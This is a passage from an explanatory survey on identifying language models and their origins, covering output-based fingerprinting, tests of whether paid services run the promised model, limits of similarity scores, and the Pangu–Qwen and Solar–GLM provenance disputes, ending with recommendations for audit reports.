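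*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) proves that the estimated map approaches the true one as the number of answers per question grows, provided the numbers of questions and models do not grow too fast. In *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025) bound the likely error when the number of answers is finite. These results concern the average difference between models on the chosen questions. Different questions would give a different map, and Helm and colleagues expect that identifying the best questions in advance requires some prior understanding of the models.

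*LLM DNA* (2025) applies a similar idea to model ancestry. It summarises each model's behaviour as a short vector, without training a classifier to extract it. Across 305 models, the vectors revealed both documented and undocumented relationships, and the researchers used them to draw a family tree.

### Naming a checkpoint from its text

An average doesn't show how varied a model's answers are, so *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of answers, one question at a time. It collects four answers from the unknown model to each of 20 questions, then finds the nearest match among reference samples from known checkpoints. Each checkpoint has eight sets of reference answers, collected under different sampling settings.

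DistDNA identified the right checkpoint 81.3% of the time from a pool of 115, mostly small ones. An adapted version of LLM DNA was right 73.7% of the time, LLMmap 63.6% and random guessing 0.9%. The 10.36% improvement given in the abstract is relative to LLM DNA's score, and the absolute difference is 7.6 percentage points. LLMmap did far better here than on the BReF benchmark, probably because it was designed to recognise the same checkpoint again, as this task required, and not to find a parent.

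Repeated answers matter because chance variation makes models look further apart than they are. If *V* is the average spread of a model's answers to a question and *R* is the number of answers per question, then

expected squared distance = true squared distance + *V*₁/*R*₁ + *V*₂/*R*₂

Even two samples from the same model are therefore some distance apart. In a test on 30 checkpoints, a trained classifier given 80 answers reached 99.8% accuracy with 16 answers to each of five questions, but 92.4% with one answer to each of 80 questions. Comparing hidden states on fixed prompts has no such noise, so adding prompts helps more than repeating the same ones.

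DistDNA identified the correct service for 448 of 516 samples (87%) from 86 live commercial services. Of the 68 errors, 63 were confusions within a model family, including 37 among versions of GLM, so it identified the correct family 99% of the time.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with much less evidence, a single answer to an ordinary prompt. They trained classifiers on the answers' vocabulary, grammar, layout and meaning. With one model from each of eight families, the classifier that combined all four was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. For pairs of Llama models, where guessing would give 50%, it was right only 61–72% of the time. The hardest pair to tell apart was Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the second is almost nine times as large.

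A classifier with 61% accuracy on one answer would be right about 99% of the time by majority vote over 101 answers, if its errors on different prompts were independent. They are probably not fully independent, since a classifier that makes errors on one kind of prompt will tend to make them on similar prompts.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of task. In the eight-family test, a classifier trained on other prompts identified the source of 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewritten texts, where the original leaves a model little freedom. Paraphrasing the answers and stripping their formatting lowered overall accuracy from 81% to 56%.

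### Checking that a service runs the promised model

A customer who pays for a named model has the narrower question of whether the service runs that model. Model Equality Testing, from Gao and colleagues, compares two samples of text, one from the service and one from a copy of the model that the examiner trusts. The main experiments used 25 prompts and ten answers to each prompt, with each answer up to 50 tokens long.

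The test scores two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where *k* is that count and the bars are averages:

MMD = *k̄*(within the reference) + *k̄*(within the service) − 2*k̄*(between them)

If the two sources are the same, answers should match across the samples about as often as within them, so the result should be near zero. Shuffling answers between the samples shows how large the result can get by chance.

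At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. A version that compared characters instead of tokens, so that it could be used on models with different tokenizers, detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family. It detected the replacement of Llama-3.1-70B by Llama-3.1-8B only 75% of the time. This weakness matters because a provider could save a lot of money with this kind of swap.

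Gao and colleagues also found that some services claiming to run a Llama model were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. The cause could be a swapped model, but it could also be faulty settings or software.

*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The examiner generates about 100 answers with a trusted local copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them using the local copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

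An even cheaper test uses one-word answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things like a random number, a colour or a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from one model to another. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Collecting all the answers cost about $0.21 per model.

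Bruckner compared the distributions of answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. With all 40 combinations of task and language, and the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of honest claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, this equal error rate was 10.6%.

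An error rate of 7.3% may be good enough for a first check on a claimed identity, but not for naming an unknown model, because at that rate each model would also match about 12 of the other 164. The honest cases were also easy, because both halves of each comparison came from the same collection of answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

Bruckner's family test removed the model itself from the references, so its family had to be recognised from relatives alone. This is why the results seem to contradict the rule that families are easier to recognise. The nearest other model belonged to the right family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Further training can also erase the resemblance between relatives. For example, a Nemotron model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

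Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen3 model, almost the same as the median distance of 0.140 between two samples from one model. Bruckner reports this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Because many wrong models also pass the test, the match is a reason to look for better evidence, such as documents or weights.

Some providers might swap the model for only a fraction of requests, which no single answer can reveal. *API-TAIL* checks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any normal temperature. In tests on 26 honest services, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

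*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates checking a claim and naming the replacement as separate tasks. It first tests whether a service is consistent with the claimed model, then measures how often its method can name the actual model and how accurately it can estimate the share of swapped answers. This order makes sense because an examiner can confidently reject a claim without having a good candidate for the replacement.

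### What similar outputs do not show

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025) that two models can have nearly the same outputs without being nearly the same inside. They study models that end with the softmax step of a language model, in which the score of each possible output *y* is the inner product of the last hidden state and a weight vector *g*(*y*).

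Two models with identical outputs can still have different hidden states. If they give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, the hidden states of one can be obtained from the other's by an invertible linear map. Such a map can change the scores from CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance.

When the outputs are only nearly identical, even the linear relationship can disappear. The paper measures the gap between outputs with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability between the two models, which is 0 when they agree exactly. According to the theorem, for any gap above 0, however small, there are pairs of models whose outputs differ by less than that but whose hidden states are far from any linear map of each other.

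The proof is easiest to follow for an image classifier. Suppose two models both give the label "cat" a probability close to 1 for the same picture, but one places cats next to dogs in its internal space and the other places them next to trucks. Their outputs differ only in which wrong label gets the tiny remaining probability. Lengthening all the label vectors *g*(*y*) pushes the probability of "cat" towards 1, so the outputs converge while the hidden states don't change.

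In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their hidden states, which would be 1 if a linear map related them, never rose above 0.001. At a divergence of 0.0001, an examiner would need about 30,000 sampled outputs on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they came from one model and not the other, whereas a few hidden states would be enough to tell the models apart.

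The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that training often produces them, and its proof covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues found a mild version of such a pair in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Two models had almost equal test losses, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not especially close. In other experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

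The paper does define a distance between outputs that, when small, guarantees similar representations. Calculating it requires the log-probabilities of almost every possible output, including very unlikely ones. If this distance is at most ε and the hidden states have *M* dimensions, the paper's measure of dissimilarity is at most 2*M*ε. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. A service that returns only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, does not supply enough data to calculate the distance.

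An examiner can therefore use outputs to recognise a model, as DistDNA does, but should not report a match as evidence that the hidden states are similar.

### What confuses tests on outputs

Sampling settings can make a model harder to identify. Temperature controls how evenly a service spreads its choices among likely and unlikely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Hu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint by 3.05 units on average, while the average distance between two models of the same family was 2.73. Comparing an unknown service with references collected at a single temperature could therefore match it to the wrong model in the same family.

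Some tests are less sensitive. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test estimated that another model had written 4% of the answers after a small change in temperature, and 53% after a complete swap to a different base model. The correct figure for the swap was 100%, so the test badly underestimated it, but still distinguished the two cases well.

The same study distinguished services running one model at different numerical precisions, but the services also belonged to different providers, so either difference could explain the result. The provider alone can matter. In Bruckner's data, ten of 34 pairs of services offering the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

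Hidden instructions can move a model even further. Helm and colleagues made 550 "models" from one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by giving each its own sentence, which was added before every question. Each sentence was about either the statistician R. A. Fisher's scientific work or his support for eugenics. On questions about Fisher, the map clearly separated the two groups, although all 550 had the same weights. A provider's hidden instructions could have the same effect. Asking questions unrelated to the service's purpose should reduce this effect, but an examiner who cannot see the instructions cannot rule it out.

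Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer. Bruckner excluded models that cannot turn this off, because answers given after reasoning have a different distribution from immediate ones. Hu and colleagues included 64 services with reasoning on and still named 83% of samples correctly, using references collected in the same mode. References also go out of date when a provider updates a model, so the examiner should collect them at about the same time as the suspect model's answers.

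### When the right model is not on the list

A method that ranks candidates always puts one of them first, even if the right one is missing. The BReF benchmark included the true parent for every suspect, so its 22 correct identifications out of 22 don't show how the method performs when the parent is absent. Parents scored 0.967 on average and beat the next candidate by an average of 0.111, so without the parent the top score would average about 0.86. That is far above the 0.53 typical of unrelated models, so an examiner could easily mistake a sibling or grandparent for the parent.

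Hu and colleagues tested how identification handles unlisted models by leaving six of 30 checkpoints off the list in each round. They first set a distance threshold meant to accept 95% of samples from listed models. It also accepted 83.5% of samples from unlisted models, and the method attributed each of those to the wrong model.

A trained filter did better. To train it, the researchers repeatedly removed a listed model from the references but kept its closest rival, so that the filter learned what a near miss looks like. They then tested it at two levels of strictness, alongside LLMmap's own detector for unknown models:

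| Rule | Unlisted models wrongly accepted | Listed models wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold, aiming to accept 95% of listed models | 83.5% | 5.0% |
| Trained filter, aiming for 95% | 52.2% | 3.8% |
| Trained filter, aiming for 80% | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| LLMmap's detector | 53.0% | 47.6% |

One sample in five in this test came from an unlisted model. At that rate, about 79% of the names given with the lenient filter would be right, and about 89% with the strict one. Both percentages would be lower if unlisted models were more common, which is likely in practice because anyone can fine-tune an open model without publishing the result.

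"None of these" therefore has to be a possible answer, and the examiner needs to measure how often the method gives it correctly. The examiner should do this by leaving some models off the list and testing on them. Some of these should be closely related to listed models, because they are much harder to reject than distantly related ones.

When the model is on the list but two candidates are nearly tied, the examiner can decline to choose between them. Hu and colleagues tested this on 30 listed checkpoints by letting DistDNA decline to answer when the gap between the two nearest was small. Its error rate was 3.1% when it answered 86% of the time, and it made no errors when it answered 49% of the time. If the two candidates are related, the examiner can still name their family and list both.

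## Using the result in audits and disputes over origin

A finding about a model's origin usually goes to someone who has to act on it, such as a rights holder, a buyer, a regulator or a court. In two recent disputes, over Huawei's Pangu and Upstage's Solar, the accusers published a high similarity score without enough evidence of how high unrelated models would score. One of the accusers later recalculated the score and no longer found the resemblance.

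### Who needs the answer

Owners of open models want to know whether others are following their licences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed REEF for owners and outside reviewers of models released under terms such as Apache 2.0 or Meta's Llama 2 licence. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Ghost in the Transformer* that most developers comply with such terms, but that some claim to have trained a model from scratch when they have only repackaged or fine-tuned a public one. They give the example of Llama3-V, which they describe as a reworked MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

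A buyer can test whether a paid service runs the promised model, and can also ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components that went into a product. If the list names the parent of a model, comparing the two models' internal representations can check that claim. This is much easier than searching for an unknown parent, because there is only one candidate.

Regulators may need to decide who counts as a model's developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

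A similarity score cannot show which side of that line a model falls on. Llemma-7B was trained on 700 billion tokens beyond Llama-2-7B's original 2 trillion, or 35% more. A single company that did all of that extra training would probably have crossed the line. CodeLlama-7B, with 500 billion extra tokens, or 25%, would have stayed below it. When Tang and colleagues ran REEF, Llemma scored 0.998 with Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama scored 0.995, so the model with more retraining looked slightly closer to the original. A comparison can only help establish which model was the original, so the regulator needs training records to measure the modification.

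Governments may also want to limit the use of models from particular countries. The chairs of two US House committees examined American companies' use of Chinese models in a joint report, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. They also noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that unknowingly buys a renamed derivative could therefore breach a licence it has never seen.

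The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, 2026). The Trump administration was separately considering requiring companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

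Rules like these would need a legal definition of origin. If an American company trains a Chinese model on another trillion tokens, a comparison may show that the result descends from the Chinese model, but lawmakers have to decide whether it still counts as Chinese-developed.

The right threshold also depends on the use. An owner who plans to accuse a competitor should tolerate missing some copies to avoid accusing an innocent developer. An agency screening software for a power grid might accept more false alarms to miss fewer copies, if a flag leads only to a request for documents. On LeafBench, REEF missed more than a third of the derived models at the strict threshold that gave it a 1% false positive rate.

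### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Each layer of such a model contains several alternative sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. On 4 July, an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by expanding Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and training it further.

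The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention weights, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. Liu and colleagues explain that the method summarises each layer's attention weights with simple statistics, then correlates the resulting sequences. HonestAGI reported similar patterns in the feed-forward weights, the other main part of each layer. It also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

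Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of reused code but not of reused weights.

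The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained available. The accusation and the denial did not settle where the weights came from, and neither included a comparison of the two models' hidden states.

The 0.927 correlation is hard to interpret without scores for many unrelated pairs. The paper's control for the feed-forward weights compared Qwen2.5-14B with another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, and the two looked clearly different. One control pair cannot show how often unrelated models match. The correlation also has only one data point per layer, so two models could score high merely because their statistics drift in the same direction with depth.

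Some evidence suggests that such sequences carry information about descent. Wang and colleagues track the singular values of attention weights through the layers in a broadly similar way. When they compared Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B with models derived from it, the scores were at least 0.70. Four comparisons with unrelated models scored 0.27 to 0.43. But they used a different statistic, and four comparisons are too few to set a threshold for Pangu.

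HonestAGI also argued that the match had survived 13 trillion tokens of further training, and took this as proof that the fingerprint is robust. This assumes that Huawei's model was derived from another model, which is what the paper was trying to prove. If Huawei trained the model from scratch, the 13 trillion tokens were its original training, and it had not inherited a fingerprint.

The paper notes that the two models have different tokenizers. This removes one common sign of descent but doesn't rule it out, since a developer can replace a tokenizer. AWM would be a more direct test if the two vocabularies share enough tokens. It ranked all ten of its expanded models above every unrelated pair.

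### Solar and GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, accused Upstage, another Korean company, of building its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. His evidence, according to KoreaTechDesk, was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights. A layer uses these weights to rescale its hidden state, multiplying each dimension by its own weight.

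The timing made the accusation more serious. Digital Today reported that five teams in a project to develop independent Korean foundation models were about to receive their first evaluation results. Some developers asked whether taxpayers were funding a copied model, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

Upstage rejected the claim, and its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a verification meeting in Seoul. Kim also denied manipulating a software licence. Upstage had reused parts of a Hugging Face codebase, which the Apache 2.0 licence allows, and it corrected the wording of its attribution. As with Pangu, the dispute mixed an argument about code with one about weights.

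Sionic AI then published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains that LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if their patterns have nothing in common. For example, (4, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, although one list rises and the other falls.

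The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If the entries of two long, unrelated lists both have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

cosine ≈ *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

Two uncorrelated lists have a cosine similarity of 0.94 when each list's standard deviation is a quarter of its mean. The Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean before computing the cosine.

Sionic AI recalculated the scores with two controls. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is a separately developed Microsoft model with the same number of hidden dimensions. The table gives the scores at the layer where each pair's raw cosine was highest.

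| Pair | Relationship | Raw cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Solar's raw cosine similarity to GLM was no higher than Phi's. Comparing each layer of Solar with every layer of GLM also did not suggest that Solar was derived from GLM. A derived model should match best at corresponding layers, but the average raw cosine was only slightly higher for layers with the same number (0.950) than for all other pairs (0.940).

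The match with INTELLECT-3 could have been trivial if its developers had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. Sionic AI checked and found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the values in the first three layers, though only by tiny amounts.

The correction removed the evidence for copying but did not prove that Upstage had trained Solar independently. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a 100-billion-parameter model, and reordering the hidden dimensions would also bring the correlation between two models' LayerNorm weights close to zero. Sionic AI concluded that these weights alone cannot show whether one model was derived from another, and recommended further tests with HuRef and REEF. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the dispute ended within days and that Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives.

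### Would hidden states have settled it?

The published analyses of Solar and GLM compared only weights. REEF would have added evidence from hidden states, but its score could have misled people too. Wang and colleagues ran REEF with two different source models, with these results:

| Source model | Scores of derived models | Scores of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 to 1.00 | Qwen2.5-7B 0.25, OPT-6.7B 0.27 |
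| Mistral-7B | 0.85 to 0.89 | Qwen2.5-7B 0.75, Yi-1.5-6B 0.83 |

Tang and colleagues adopt a threshold of 0.5 from the REEF paper. At that threshold, both unrelated models would count as descendants of Mistral-7B, and Yi-1.5-6B would still count as one at 0.8. The gap between Yi and the lowest-scoring true descendant was only 0.02. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.25 with Llama-2-7B and 0.75 with Mistral-7B, which supports the view that unusually low scores with Llama-2-7B explain much of the conflict over REEF's baseline.

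A REEF score of 0.8 between Solar and GLM would have meant little without scores for other large mixture-of-experts models of similar age. Sionic AI's second analysis had the right design because it included a known descendant and an unrelated model for comparison with the disputed pair, but one of each is too few to estimate error rates.

### What a match leaves open

A similarity score doesn't show which model came first. Release dates can mislead too, because a company may have finished a model long before releasing it. An owner can create better evidence by depositing a cryptographic hash of the weights with a third party at the time of training. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file.

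Owners can also deposit fingerprints of their models in a registry. For Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, Tang and colleagues calculate that storing the weights for direct comparison would take almost 4 million MiB, while a TrFP fingerprint takes 0.14 MiB. A registry could therefore hold many fingerprints per model. An owner would be wise to deposit several, each from a different private probe set, because a probe set becomes much less useful once a dispute has made it public.

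A close match doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use the original model. INTELLECT-3's developers say openly that they fine-tuned it from GLM-4.5-Air, and the two models match almost perfectly. A model fine-tuned in breach of a licence could match just as closely. Whether there was a breach depends on the licence, the attribution and what the developer told customers or funders.

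**Whether the developer reused weights or outputs.** The House report says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities, which is distillation rather than copying weights. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists both the origin of models and possible unauthorized distillation among the subjects of the inquiry. The two need different evidence. Comparing hidden states can help to show that a product contains a renamed Chinese model, but it cannot reliably show that a Chinese model learned from an American model's answers, and a low score would not refute that allegation. Account records and query logs are more relevant evidence of distillation.

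A match also does not show how much of the suspect model's value came from its parent. Two fine-tuned models can both score 0.99 with the same base, even if one developer changed little and the other added years of specialist work. A court assessing damages would need separate evidence of how much the parent contributed.

### False claims and concealment

Ordinary error rates assume that nobody is trying to influence the result. Liu and colleagues distinguish attempts to remove evidence of identity from attempts to forge it, and measure the success of each from the method's error rates under attack:

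success of removal = 1 − true positive rate

success of forgery = false positive rate

A method with no false matches among ordinary models may still be easy to fool deliberately.

An owner who controls the inputs can choose ones that make an unrelated model look related. This can also happen unintentionally, as in the five-dataset comparison, where all seven unrelated models scored above 0.5 on the SST2 prompts. *FIT-Print*, which Tang and colleagues cite, found that conventional fingerprints are vulnerable to false ownership claims.

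Running the same inputs on reference models reveals inputs that make every model look related, but it may miss those chosen to make one suspect model look related. The accuser should therefore not be the only party choosing the inputs, especially after gaining access to the suspect model.

A copier can try to train a model to look different from its source, but in the TrFP tests this largely failed on the owner's private prompts. Tang and colleagues tried it on Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, assuming that the copier knew exactly how TrFP works. Stronger attempts lowered the similarity on the private prompts only slightly further and increasingly damaged the model's performance.

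This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment covered only two models, one lightweight form of fine-tuning and one private probe set. Tang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. The probe set also protects the owner only while it stays secret. The developer of a suspect model could gradually learn which changes lower the similarity by seeing exact scores from repeated tests, so an examiner should limit how often the developer can request one.

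Keeping the prompts secret is unfair to the accused, who cannot check them. A neutral examiner could solve much of this by drawing prompts at random from a large pool after both sides have handed over their models. The examiner would publish a hash of the list before the test and the list itself afterwards. The owner could not tailor the prompts to the suspect model, the accused could not train against them, and both sides' experts could repeat the calculation.

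### Whether the hidden states are genuine

REEF and TrFP assume that the examiner has the suspect model's real hidden states. But the examiner can't reliably tell from a file of numbers which model produced it. A supplier could send states from the wrong checkpoint by mistake, or deliberately send states from an unrelated model.

The safest arrangement is for the auditor to obtain the weights and compute the hidden states independently. That leaves the question of whether these are the weights that customers actually use. The auditor can check this in three steps:

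1. Record a hash of the supplied weights, so that nobody can later exchange the file unnoticed.
2. Send prompts to the live service through an ordinary customer account, without warning the supplier, and compare the answers with those of the supplied copy, using the tests developed for paid services.
3. Repeat this at random times, because the supplier may update the model or send some requests to a different one.

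The comparison must allow for legitimate differences in serving software and numerical precision. It may also fail to distinguish the supplied model from a close relative, since tests on text are weakest at telling apart models in the same family.

If the supplier refuses to release the weights, the auditor can choose prompts on the spot and watch the supplier's staff run them. The auditor can also ask for the final hidden states and the output weights, calculate the next-token probabilities from them, and compare these with the probabilities from the live service. A mismatch would reveal a problem if the settings are the same. A match is weaker evidence, because models with similar outputs can have different hidden states and the check does not cover the middle layers that REEF uses.

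Some secure processors can sign a record of the software and files they have loaded. An auditor could use this record to link a live service to a particular weights file without receiving a copy, but would have to trust the hardware maker and inspect the program that reads out the hidden states. Without this link, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the supplied file, not about the deployed product.

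### What an audit report should state

Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating an identification method for a stated type of access, a stated threshold and a stated set of changes to the model. For a single case, the audit report should give:

- The question at issue: whether the models are the same checkpoint, whether one derives from the other, or whether their developers trained them independently. It should also say whether "derived" includes distilled models.
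- The exact files compared, with their hashes, sources and release dates.
- Who supplied the weights or hidden states, and what links them to the deployed product.
- Why the examiner suspected this source, and how many other candidates the search covered.
- The prompts, who chose them, and whether that person had already seen the suspect's results. If the prompts must stay private, the report should give a hash of the list.
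- The layer, token position, prompt format, numerical precision and software.
- The similarity measure with all its settings, and the threshold, with the date on which the examiner fixed it.
- The score on every dataset, including any that contradict the conclusion, next to the scores of unrelated reference models and known descendants of the source.
- The true and false positive rates at that threshold, the number of separate model families behind them, and the kinds of alteration tested.
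- The result of comparing the weights, or the reason why this was impossible.
- How well shared training data, a common ancestor or imitation could explain the result.
- The evidence on dates, licences and permission, separately from the similarity scores.
- Who paid for the examination, and what another examiner would need in order to repeat it.
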